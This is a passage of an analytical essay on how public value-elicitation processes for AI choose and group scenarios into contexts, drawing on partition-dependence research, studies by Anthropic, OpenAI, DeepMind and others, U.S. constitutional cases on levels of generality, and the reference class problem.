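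Bogard and colleagues trained their participants first and excluded those who failed a quiz, about a quarter of the otherwise eligible sample. In one study they also told participants how much of the country's wealth the richer half actually owned. Participants still said that half should ideally own 73% of the wealth when it appeared as five groups and 66% when it appeared as two. Showing each group's average wealth instead of its total worked better. The choice of groups changed how fair participants thought a distribution was when they saw totals, but made no statistically significant difference when they saw averages, which take account of group size. Designers of a value elicitation could similarly ask how much a value matters in a typical scenario instead of asking people to divide 100 points among contexts, though they would need a way to choose typical scenarios.

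Letting people give a range of probabilities instead of a single number does not remove the bias, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

Another approach is to use several divisions and compare the answers. In the privacy example, averaging the two reported weights gives 42%, which is still too high. But if the model is right, we can use the two answers to solve for λ and recover the person's own weight of 40%. The 2007 paper on splitting bias applied a more elaborate version to employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights from a flat list and another from a list with headings and subheadings, and the model estimated the weights without the bias. Clemen and Ulu have preliminary evidence that their own method reduces the bias in probabilities.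 However, when people are asked twice, their first answers can influence their later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model this effect together with the effect of the division in online surveys and workbooks.

Corrections of this kind need data on individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that large-group averages don't show how any one person behaves. The averages in the privacy example would be the same if 70 out of 100 people reported their own weights exactly and the other 30 divided the total equally among the headings. Privacy would lead on average by 46% to 41%, but 70 people would still put honesty first. If everyone were partly biased, as in the original example, all 100 would put privacy first. A group average therefore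 can't show whether splitting a heading would change the result of a vote.

Replications suggest that the effect is real but depends on the task. *Partition dependence in consumer choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 people choosing sweets from bowls, although Fox, Ratner and Lieb had reported one in 2005. Li and Feldman planned to repeat three other studies from the 2005 paper, including those on financial aid and charities, and Ding and Feldman report that this replication succeeded. *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2022) includes a reviewer's concern that dividing a university's financial aid is more hypothetical for strangers online than it was for the university's own students.

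### Language models as judges

Elicitation processes also rely on judgements by language models, and these too can depend on how items are grouped. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested models that assess several items in one prompt. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmfulness and grading for the five main models. Rewording the instructions or renaming labels changed at most about 8%. New batches changed less than 4% of star ratings, where there was less ambiguity. In the moral graph study, a model compared each new values card with several existing cards, so its decision about whether two cards matched may have depended on which other cards were included.

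Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found an effect closer to splitting bias. They kept the content the same but changed which records six models treated as separate pieces of evidence. Wrongly splitting one source into several added 10 to 33 percentage points to its influence, and wrongly merging separate sources removed 9 to 32. A model that summarises interviews could therefore give too much weight to a participant whose views are split across several records.

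As with people, uncertainty seems to make models easier to sway. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that cues in a prompt had more effect on choices between premium and standard products when a model had no clear preference without them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models were more consistent than people in at least one respect, as the probabilities they gave for pairs of opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100%. None of these experiments asked a model to weigh values, so they don't show how far its moral judgements would change if designers redrew the contexts.

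### How far this applies to moral judgements

The studies of wealth and financial aid come closest to moral judgement, because participants had to decide what was fair. The effect can extend to policy support. When Bogard and colleagues showed 391 people the same unequal distribution in two ways, 56% supported redistribution after seeing each group's total wealth and 71% after seeing average wealth.

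But these judgements all involve amounts. Someone can firmly believe that a society should be more equal without knowing what percentage the richest fifth should own. The categories may then affect how the person turns that value into a number without changing the value itself.

Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation judged whether one value was wiser than another in a single context, rather than dividing anything among a list of contexts, so the bias towards equal shares has little to act on in the vote itself. Support theory suggests that the way a context is described could still matter. "When the user is grieving, ill or afraid" may bring to mind reasons for gentleness that "when the user is in distress" does not, even if both descriptions cover the same scenarios. The experiments on probabilities and budgets make this effect plausible, but they can't show how large it would be or whether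 people with strong moral convictions would resist it.

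## How existing AI processes chose their scenarios

AI companies and academic researchers have run several processes to ask people how AI should behave. We can compare them by who chose the scenarios, who grouped them into contexts, whether participants could change either, and how the designers combined the results. In the moral graph study, the designers chose the scenarios, a language model wrote the contexts, participants could change neither, and the designers used PageRank to select the winning values. In its best-known process, Anthropic asked participants a single question about everything a chatbot might do.

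### One question for every situation

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, or constitution. Anthropic wrote its first list itself, then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to produce one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot, without giving them any scenarios.

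Participants used a version of Pol.is. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own, which gave them more freedom than participants had in the moral graph study. A statement could even include its own context, as in the resulting principle that favours responses accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, but the researchers decided which ones stayed. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275. They counted a statement that AI should report illegal activity as irrelevant, because a new list of principles can't give a chatbot the means to report anything.

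Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B).

A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with scores only 0.67, even though its overall support is also about 86%. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement would get in.

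*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule, but the requirement for support in both groups is stricter than that and protects a minority of people who vote alike. A rule can still score well in both groups if it suits most conversations but works badly in a few, so the requirement does not protect less common situations.

Scenarios entered the process later, as the prompts the model answered during training. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for the public's principles as for Anthropic's to compare the two models fairly. They acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. A principle about disability has little effect on training if few prompts involve disability.

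The trained model also had to choose which principle mattered most when two conflicted. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about a child who refuses to take Ritalin. They had Claude 2.1 choose the most relevant principle from Anthropic's constitution at each turn. It first chose one against giving medical advice and then, when the parent felt overwhelmed, one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". The elicitation had left out contexts, but choosing a principle still depended on them, so the model had to infer what kind of situation it was in.

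### The same method with a single scenario

Klingefjord and colleagues repeated Anthropic's process on a smaller scale to compare it with their own. They ran Pol.is twice, each time with 300 people chosen to represent the US. One run used Anthropic's general question. The other showed the message from the Christian girl considering an abortion and asked how ChatGPT should respond to "questions like this one".

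That phrase leaves each participant to decide what the context covers. One person might think of questions about abortion, another of any hard decision, and another of any message from a religious user. They would then vote on the same statements with different situations in mind.

The two runs could have shown how the breadth of a question affects what people agree on. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that Anthropic's process produced vague rules, such as one that favours the response with "the most good qualities". A question about a single scenario might produce more specific advice. They published the Pol.is report on each run, but their paper compares participants' ratings of the processes, not the statements that won.

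Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the runs differed in their starting material as well as in the question. The general run started with 25 seed statements from Anthropic's process, although Huang and colleagues count only 21. The abortion run started with 25 opening replies from participants in the moral graph study.

### Prompts that started from a company's own rules

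For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI selected a set of prompts from imaginary users in advance. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed up to 20 of these prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same study. The researchers started with realistic scenarios for twelve principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly consider subjective, including "Be empathetic" and "Express uncertainty". After removing low-quality material, they had 986 prompts. Participants could therefore disagree with OpenAI on matters that staff already considered open to debate, but they could not add prompts about rules that staff considered settled or topics that the Model Spec did not cover.

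To compare participants' views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. To measure agreement for each section, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rate each conversation's relevance to the section from 1 to 5, and counted only conversations rated 5. Each section thus became a context, and a language model decided which prompts belonged to it. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

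A prompt can easily fit more than one section. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". OpenAI's note refers readers to "Be empathetic", but the prompt could also come under the principle of presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Disagreement about the best answer would then count against that principle instead.

The CoVal dataset avoids this problem by giving each prompt its own list of criteria for a good answer, so the criteria give no direct guidance on other prompts. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. No other participant saw these additions, so each was rated only by its writer.

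The fuller version of CoVal gives these additions a lot of weight. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 therefore has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10, the same as one that 16 people rate 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). Nobody knows whether other participants would have agreed with the one person's rating. A language model helped choose the criteria for the shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt.

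A model's final score is its average over all the prompts, and Hitzig and colleagues say that different prompts would lead to different criteria and scores. In the 2025 study, OpenAI also acknowledges that the prompts it selected "shaped the feedback".

Researchers and language models turned the feedback into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI reviewed these internally and adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest. It did not check the final proposals with participants.

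### Cases that the public can edit

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a method that resembles how courts build up case law. They collected 33 legal questions, many from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer an AI should give and named the facts ("dimensions" in the paper) that affected their judgement.

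In one case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks about legal strategy. The experts' dimensions included where the company operates, whether children play the games and what data the advertising providers collect. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the case along each dimension. For example, the advertising providers collect no data in one variant, collect it without sharing it in another, and share it with the company in a third.

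These variants could help show where to draw the boundary between contexts. If people approve of the same answers in all three, one context may be enough, but if sharing the data changes their judgement, the third variant may need its own context. None of the other processes asked which facts would change people's judgement.

Members of the public then rate how appropriate and harmful different answers are. They can also edit a case, change its dimension or ask for more finely graded variants, and other people judge the edited cases. An AI would treat the stored judgements as precedents for similar questions. Questions without a close precedent would become new cases, so the collection could grow beyond what the researchers first chose.

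The paper describes the public stage but reports no results from it, so we don't know how much people would change. The experts also have an early advantage, because they name the dimensions before the public sees any variants. Klingefjord and colleagues object to a related method from two of the same researchers because someone has to decide beforehand who counts as an expert. The AI, or its designer, also still has to judge which cases are similar.

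### Four priorities that add up to 100%

Google DeepMind's *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when designers leave a question open, though it is more about public policy than about how a chatbot should reply. The researchers tested AI agents that represent people in a group discussion. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people drafted rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Of the 1,000 final policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action.

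The researchers wanted to study lasting disagreement, so they replaced the open drafting with budgets. Each topic had four priorities, and the group had to divide the whole budget among them. In this format, 746 Americans each tried three processes on topics drawn at random from a set of six. Participants could explain their views to an agent or join a discussion themselves, but the priorities stayed fixed. After each round, a language model drafted the group's budget.

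The researchers worded the priorities partly so that simulated people would divide the money fairly evenly. This was sensible for an experiment on influence, since an obvious favourite would leave little to argue about. But because the even spread of support was partly a design choice, it can't be taken as a finding about what the public wants.

The choice of headings may also have affected the answers through partition dependence. Under "AI and Privacy", three of the four priorities were about personal data: getting consent for its use, collecting less of it, and giving people ownership of it. The fourth was limiting government surveillance. Splitting the money equally among the four priorities would give personal data 75% and surveillance 25%. If each subject had one heading, an equal split would give each 50%.

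One result suggests that the format itself produces a lot of agreement. In a run with 6,000 simulated discussions, a group's budget overlapped with each simulated member's preferred budget by 75% on average. Budgets from other groups overlapped by 69%, so being represented in the discussion added only six percentage points. Some of the 69% must reflect shared views, but someone who wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 already overlaps by 80% with an equal split.

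### The processes side by side

In most of these processes participants could write something of their own, but only Feng and colleagues planned to let them change the scenarios.

| Process | Who chose the scenarios | Who grouped them | Could participants change them? | How the designers combined results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Nobody for the vote; researchers for training | Nobody | No, but they could add statements | Agreement across two groups of voters |
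| Pol.is run on abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues | Researchers | Each participant, in effect | No, but they could add statements | Votes on statements |
| OpenAI | Staff | A language model, by section of the Model Spec | No, but they could explain their rankings | Proposals, then internal review |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Staff | Nobody; each prompt stood alone | No, but they could add criteria | Average over prompts |
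| Feng and colleagues | Researchers, partly from Reddit | Legal experts named the dimensions | Yes, in the planned public stage | Judgements stored as precedents |
| Anthis and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers, under four priorities | No | A budget drafted by a language model |

### Who controls the questions

DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on public deliberation. Chwalisz credits AI companies with setting new precedents but objects that they still set the agenda, often leave key questions off it, and treat the results as advice. She asks whether a process can really oversee the organisation that commissioned it or mainly helps that organisation look legitimate.

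An essay from the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, makes a similar argument about framing. It criticises Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme through which OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023. According to the essay, the programme assumed that AI belongs in public decision-making and asked how AI could improve democracy, when it should have asked how to develop AI democratically. The programme supported both the moral graph study and Case Repositories, so OpenAI's influence extended beyond the studies its own staff ran.

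The essay also criticises Anthropic's process for giving participants too little context, and cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence. These statements may also be vague because the question was so broad, since people who have to write one rule for every conversation have little reason to be specific.

The published methods support much of this criticism. OpenAI derived its prompts from its own rules, and Anthropic matched the length of the public's constitution to that of its own. Neither company agreed in advance to follow the results. But an independent sponsor would have the same agenda-setting power, since somebody also has to write the questions for a citizens' assembly.

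One reply to the critics is that researchers have to start somewhere. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the process. DeepMind's experience with open drafting also suggests that people given no starting text can agree easily, though the evidence comes only from simulated people. OpenAI has described its early pilots as part of an iterative process and said they do not yet reflect broad perspectives.

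This is a good argument for having a starting set, but a weaker one for keeping it fixed. In Anthropic's process, participants' statements soon outnumbered the seed statements. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, but they did not test this by repeating the process with different seeds. OpenAI's participants had no similar chance to outnumber the original prompts with their own.

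Another reply is that the scenarios come from real use. This is largely true of the legal questions from Reddit, although people who post there may have different problems from people who ask a chatbot in private. It is less true of OpenAI's prompts, which were synthetic even if the scenarios behind them were realistic. Records of real use also don't show how to group the questions. Even if the parent's question about beliefs is common, its frequency wouldn't show whether it is mainly about empathy, religion or neutrality.

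Releasing the data is a better safeguard, because outsiders can then repeat the analysis with different choices. Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes and the code that produced the constitution. OpenAI published its participants' responses and the full set of CoVal criteria, so anyone can now group the 986 prompts differently. Anthis and colleagues plan to release their code and data.

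The data still contain no judgements on scenarios that nobody asked about. About 17 people contributed to each CoVal prompt, so results for a context with only a few prompts would be unreliable. An analyst can regroup the votes from Anthropic's process by participant or statement, but not by scenario, because participants voted on general rules.

### No process tested a second set of contexts

None of these teams reports having regrouped its scenarios to see whether the results would change. Some of them ran tests that came close.

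Hitzig and colleagues checked their scores in a second study with 982 people, 297 of whom were new. These participants compared new answers and preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the criteria carry over to other people and other answers. But the study reused 140 of the original prompts, so it did not test whether the criteria carry over to other scenarios.

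OpenAI tested two ways of using a reasoning model to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one, the model looked for patterns of disagreement across large batches of conversations, and in the other it examined one conversation at a time. The proposals overlapped substantially, which is mildly reassuring because reading conversations together or separately might have led to different rules. However, OpenAI gives no figure for the overlap, and the test did not compare different sets of contexts.

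DeepMind's drafting experiment allows a comparison between a broad context and narrower ones. In half of the 1,000 discussions, Anthis and colleagues gave the agents a setting for the swarm, chosen at random from software, laboratory research, customer accounts, logistics and public administration. The other half discussed swarms in general. They varied the settings to get a richer sample and report the results for all 1,000 discussions together. Separating the results by setting would show whether simulated people writing rules for a laboratory want different things from those writing rules for all swarms.

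## Whether some boundaries are right whoever draws them

None of these teams tried a second set of contexts, but that would matter less if one set were correct. A doctor who treats viral and bacterial infections as one illness will prescribe useless antibiotics, and colleagues who had no part in choosing the categories can show that they are wrong. If contexts also have correct boundaries, designers can only get them right or wrong, and anyone can point out their mistakes.

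Parenting and medicine have values of their own, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, so some contexts seem to exist before any designer describes them. This gives some support to the view that some boundaries are right whoever draws them. But designers can't rely on custom alone, because the boundaries people live by may not suit a chatbot. A parent who asks about a child's medication is in both contexts at once. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that the ideal role for an AI in therapy may differ from a human therapist's.

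### Relevant differences

The old principle of treating like cases alike puts two scenarios in the same context unless they differ in a morally relevant way, meaning one that gives the AI a reason to act on a different value. A user's fear, for example, may be a reason for gentleness. The principle rules out many partitions, such as one context for Mondays and another for Tuesdays.

However, people who disagree about values often disagree about which differences are relevant. Suppose one user asks whether to end a pregnancy and another asks whether to leave a career. Someone who thinks abortion is the woman's choice alone may see two people making big decisions about their own lives. Someone who thinks a foetus has a right to life sees a third party in the first case, and might group it with a question about turning off a relative's life support. The moral graph study used the context "when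 the user has a decision to make", which suits the first view and was in place before anyone voted.

The problem is worse in a moral graph, because each values card expresses a view about which features of a situation matter. People with different cards will therefore tend to draw different boundaries. Designers who want to split contexts only at relevant differences need to know already which value is right, but they are drawing the contexts to find that out.

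The principle still has some use. People who disagree about abortion may agree that it matters whether the user is 14 or 34. When people with opposed values pick out the same fact, designers have a good reason to consider separating contexts by that fact. The experts in Case Repositories could have agreed in this way when they named dimensions.

### How broadly to describe a right

American judges have argued about a similar problem for decades. The Constitution protects "liberty" without listing what the word covers, and a law that restricts a right the Supreme Court considers fundamental seldom survives. To decide whether a newly claimed right qualifies, judges compare it with rights the Court has already protected. Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, argue that the outcome depends on how abstractly judges describe those rights. For example, in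 *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives. That decision gives little support to a right to abortion if it protected only contraception, but may give much more if it protected decisions about whether to have children.

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), Michael Hardwick challenged a Georgia law against sodomy. The majority asked whether the Constitution gave homosexuals a fundamental right to engage in sodomy. They sorted the earlier cases under headings such as child rearing, marriage and contraception, found that Hardwick's claim fitted none of them, and upheld the law. The dissenters thought the same cases protected a person's control over their intimate relationships, which would include Hardwick's. Georgia's law also applied to heterosexual couples, so the majority did not have to treat the case as one about homosexuality. Although Tribe had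 represented Hardwick before the Court, he and Dorf accept that both descriptions of the earlier cases were at least arguable.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). The majority wrote that the question the Court asked in 1986 showed a "failure to appreciate the extent of the liberty at stake". They thought it demeaned Hardwick's claim, just as describing marriage as a right to have sex would demean a married couple. Someone who believes in correct boundaries could cite this as a mistake that critics pointed out and the Court eventually fixed. But the comparison with marriage persuades only people who already think the two relationships are alike in the way that matters. The Court also did not settle on describing rights broadly. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it looked for a tradition of protecting abortion specifically, found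 none, and overruled *Roe v. Wade*.

In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), Justice Antonin Scalia proposed a rule that was supposed to work whoever applied it. Michael was the biological father of a girl whose mother was married to another man, and California law treated the husband as the father. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, asked whether American tradition protected parenthood. Scalia asked whether it protected a father in Michael's position, and concluded that it didn't. He asked why judges who considered a category as broad as parenthood should stop there and not go on to family relationships, or to emotional attachments in general. His rule was that judges should use the most specific tradition that either protects the claimed right or denies it protection, because he thought general traditions give such vague guidance that they let judges "dictate rather than discern" society's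 views.

The equivalent for an AI would be to use the narrowest context that contains any judgements. Scalia's rule looks neutral, but only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined the footnote that set it out. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy declined to because the Court had sometimes described traditions more generally.

Tribe and Dorf mainly object that specificity has no single scale. Michael had a long but sporadic relationship with the mother and had played a part in the child's early life. No tradition covers a father with all of these features, so a judge has to ignore some of them. If the judge ignores Michael's relationship with the child, the relevant tradition is the one on adulterous fathers, who had no protection. Ignoring the adultery instead puts Michael among fathers who helped to raise their children, and earlier cases had given such fathers some protection.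 The rule gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions, and Scalia had already chosen one by describing Michael as an adulterous father.

An AI would soon run into the same difficulty. Suppose a grieving user asks for medical advice, and the designers have collected judgements on grief and on medical advice but not on the two together. Neither context is narrower than the other. A description with five features can be generalised in five ways by dropping one feature, and in 31 ways by dropping one or more.

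A description can also decide the question in advance. Tribe and Dorf warn that if judges build the government's reason for restricting a right into the definition of the right, free speech can become a right to libel public officials. "When a user wants help ending an unborn life" and "when a user is making a decision about her own body" could cover the same scenarios, but each nearly states which value should win. Designers can't avoid this just by leaving out details. Scalia objected that if judges considered fatherhood in isolation, a man who had fathered a child by rape would have the same interest in the child as any other father.

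Tribe and Dorf want judges to work out the reasons behind earlier decisions and settle on a description of the protected right before they apply it to the new claim. This should expose some descriptions that lawyers invent to win a case, because these often fit the earlier outcomes but not the reasons for them. Designers could similarly fix a context before they know which value wins in it.

People who use this method can still disagree. Tribe and Dorf took it from Justice John Marshall Harlan, who used it in 1961 to argue that the Constitution protected married couples' use of contraception. Harlan did not think this protection extended to gay relationships, but Tribe and Dorf, using the same method, think it does. In a 1997 opinion quoted in *Finding Rights Specifically*, Justice David Souter accepted that how broadly a judge states the competing principles may decide a case. According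 to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, when precedents support several rules equally well, judges choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and AI models need guidance for the same situation.

### Splitting where judgements differ

Designers could try to avoid arguments about relevance by putting two scenarios in separate contexts only when participants judge them differently. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a comparable test for probabilities from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called a class homogeneous if selecting a smaller group from within it would not change the probability. Similarly, a context would be homogeneous if dividing it further would not change the share of people who favour each value.

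This works quite well on the earlier example with six scenarios. Value A had the support of 92 people out of 100 on leaving a marriage, 85 on giving up a career, and 40 on each of the four everyday choices. The gap between 85 and 40 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 92 and 85 could easily be chance, since one at least that large would turn up about 12% of the time even if the public felt the same about both questions. A standard statistical test would put marriage and career in one context and the everyday choices in another. It would reject "home" and "work" as contexts, because each mixes scenarios with clearly different levels of support.

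But the number of contexts then depends on how many judgements the designers collect. If they collected 300 per scenario and the percentages stayed the same, the gap between marriage and career would also pass the test, and each would get its own context. Designers can avoid this by splitting only where the winning value changes.

The boundaries also depend on which scenarios the designers include. Suppose support for A rises steadily with how much the user has at stake, from 40% for trivial choices to 90% for the most serious. Designers who ask only about the two extremes will find a 50-point gap and draw two contexts. If they instead ask 100 people about each of 11 scenarios, with support rising five points from one to the next, they will find no significant gap between neighbouring scenarios. They could still draw a boundary where A gains a majority, but chance would determine which side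 the scenarios near 50% ended up on.

People's judgements may also differ for bad reasons. If participants wanted an AI to be less patient with users who write poor English, this standard would give those users a separate context and a less patient AI. To prevent that, designers have to decide that the quality of a user's English is irrelevant, which brings back the argument they were trying to avoid.

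The judgements also sort the scenarios into groups without describing what each group has in common. Marriage and career might be grouped as "decisions that are hard to reverse" or as "decisions about love and work", and both descriptions fit all 600 judgements. Only the first covers a user who is thinking about getting a tattoo, so whether A or B governs the answer depends on which description the designers write down. Tribe and Dorf compare legal precedents to *Great Expectations*, for which Dickens wrote an unhappy ending and then a happy one. Readers prefer one or the other, but the story before the ending fits both.

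Taken to its limit, splitting by disagreement puts every scenario in its own context, because any two scenarios differ in some way and a large enough sample will usually detect a difference in how people judge them. Even before the data become too thin, such narrow contexts are useless for judging new scenarios. Tribe and Dorf criticise opinions in which Supreme Court justices treated each medium as having its own law of free speech, with one for billboards and another for trucks carrying loudspeakers. On that approach, compact discs would have needed a different law from phonograph records, and judges would have had no law to apply when the first disc appeared.

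### The reference class problem

Probability has the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that an event can be classified in various ways and that its probability can change with the classification. An insurer estimating the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year has to look at people like her. Roth and Tolbert point out that no one else is identical to Alice in every way. The insurer therefore has to ignore some differences, and the death rate it finds depends on which ones it ignores.

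They illustrate the problem with a rodeo that many people entered without paying. In a slightly altered version, 1,000 people attended and 20 paid. Ten of those attending were former Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that Alfred failed to pay is 98% judged by the whole crowd, 10% by the scouts and 33% by the Canadians. (In the published version only ten people paid, which gives the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, so one person must be both, and that can only be Alfred.)

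Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect the main theories of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers have seen it as a flaw only in the theory that defines probability as frequency. Hájek's argument suggests that a better voting rule or a new definition of a value won't remove the problem from value elicitation. Anyone who uses judgements on old scenarios to guide an AI in a new one has to decide which old scenarios are similar enough to count.

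Roth and Tolbert also show that people who make many predictions, instead of one, can use data to reduce their disagreements. Suppose two teams draw different contexts, and each uses its own to predict what share of people would favour A in new scenarios. For one large group of scenarios, the first team predicts 80% on average and the second predicts 50%. They can settle this by collecting judgements on a sample from the group. Whatever the true figure is, at least one team is wrong by 15 points or more and has to correct its predictions. Each correction makes that team more accurate overall, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop when the two teams rarely disagree by much. In one illustration, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two prediction models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

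This is the best reason to think that boundaries can be wrong in a way outsiders could show. A team whose contexts predict people's judgements badly has made a mistake, whatever its members think about ethics. But testing those predictions needs far more data than the roughly 1,500 votes in the moral graph study, and the teams must first agree on which population of scenarios to sample. The test also can't settle an individual case such as Alfred's. And it only establishes what people would say, so two people may agree completely about what a survey would find and still disagree about whether abortion is like a career change.

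### Whether values carry over between scenarios

If people endorsed the same values in every context, it would hardly matter where the boundaries were drawn. The moral graph study seems to offer evidence that they do, since participants endorsed cards from their own scenario about as often as cards from the other two (38.2% and 38.3% of the time).

Klingefjord and colleagues reasoned that if values did not carry over, participants would pick only cards from their own scenario. The results clearly rule out that extreme case, but some values could still carry over well and others badly.

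The bigger weakness is that the software chose cards close to each participant's own value. Someone who had written about curiosity in the parenting scenario would tend to see cards about curiosity and learning, whichever scenario they came from, so a card that made sense only for a pregnant teenager would seldom reach a participant who was thinking about homework.

The choice of which cards to show could hide a difference between scenarios, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose people endorse 40% of the cards from their own scenario. A quarter of the cards from other scenarios are general enough that people endorse 40% of them too, but they endorse only 10% of the rest. Participants who saw a random selection would endorse 17.5% of the cards from other scenarios. If the software showed them only the general cards, they would endorse 40%, and the difference between scenarios would vanish.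 The interviews may also have helped to produce general cards, since designers can adjust how specific the chatbot makes them, according to Klingefjord and colleagues.

Even with randomly chosen cards, a value could have the same endorsement rate in every scenario and win only some of them. If 38% of people endorse value A in each of two scenarios, while 50% endorse value B in the first and 25% in the second, A's rate stays the same, but B wins the first scenario and A wins the second.

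The test also compared scenarios rather than contexts. A context such as distress can arise in a conversation about abortion or about homework, so a value that suits distressed users could carry over between those scenarios and still be wrong for calm users. Klingefjord and colleagues need something like this to be true, since they argue elsewhere in the paper that values are highly contextual and that limiting each one to a bounded area makes an AI less likely to push it too far. The 38% figures are therefore weak evidence that boundaries matter little. A stronger test would show people random cards in several contexts and check whether the winners changed.

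### How many partitions survive

The six-scenario example shows roughly how far these standards can limit designers. If no context may contain two scenarios with different majority winners, marriage and career must stay apart from the four everyday choices, which leaves 30 of the 203 possible groupings. In all 30, A governs the first two scenarios and B governs the other four, so the designers can no longer change the result by regrouping. If they also may not put scenarios with the same winner in separate contexts, only one grouping is left.

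This works for any number of values as long as the designers count votes and each scenario has a clear winner. It does not work under PageRank, where a value can win two contexts separately and lose when they are merged. It also requires enough judgements on every scenario to identify the winner reliably, and a public content to let the majority decide which differences are relevant.

Under those conditions, designers have almost no power over scenarios that people have already judged. But nearly all of a chatbot's conversations involve scenarios that people haven't judged, and the one grouping that remains doesn't determine whether the tattoo belongs with the marriage or with the broadband plan. Designers can reject descriptions that are loaded, that depend on features everyone considers irrelevant, or that predict new judgements badly. Several reasonable descriptions will usually remain,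 and people with different values will have different reasons for choosing among them.

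## Letting participants draw the contexts

When several reasonable sets of contexts remain, the designers can leave the choice to others. They could ask participants to supply the scenarios, let them challenge a context that seems wrong, give the questions to a separate body, or divide the work of drawing contexts between rivals. Most of the evidence on how well these approaches work comes from outside AI.

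### Participants supply the scenarios

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 people from around the world choose what to discuss with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, rated the answers, and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations.

The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. These short instructions had a large effect on the topics. Abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict came up more when people were asked for something controversial, and relationships, job searches and religion when they were asked for something important. When people could discuss anything, they more often asked about recipes, travel and popular culture. Designers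 can therefore influence which parts of life a process covers even if participants write every prompt.

The topics also depended on who took part. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. All the participants were adults who spoke English and did paid tasks online, so nobody under 18 could contribute a scenario, although two of the three scenarios in the moral graph study concerned young people.

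Participants chose the scenarios in PRISM, but software sorted their opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity, and GPT-4 Turbo named the topics. About 30% of the prompts, or roughly 2,400, fit none of the topics. If designers had used these topics as contexts, the most unusual requests would probably have had no context.

The mix of conversations affected the results too. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where any topic was allowed, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Differences in topic didn't explain all the disagreement, however. Kirk and colleagues found 14 people, half of them religious, who had all asked whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

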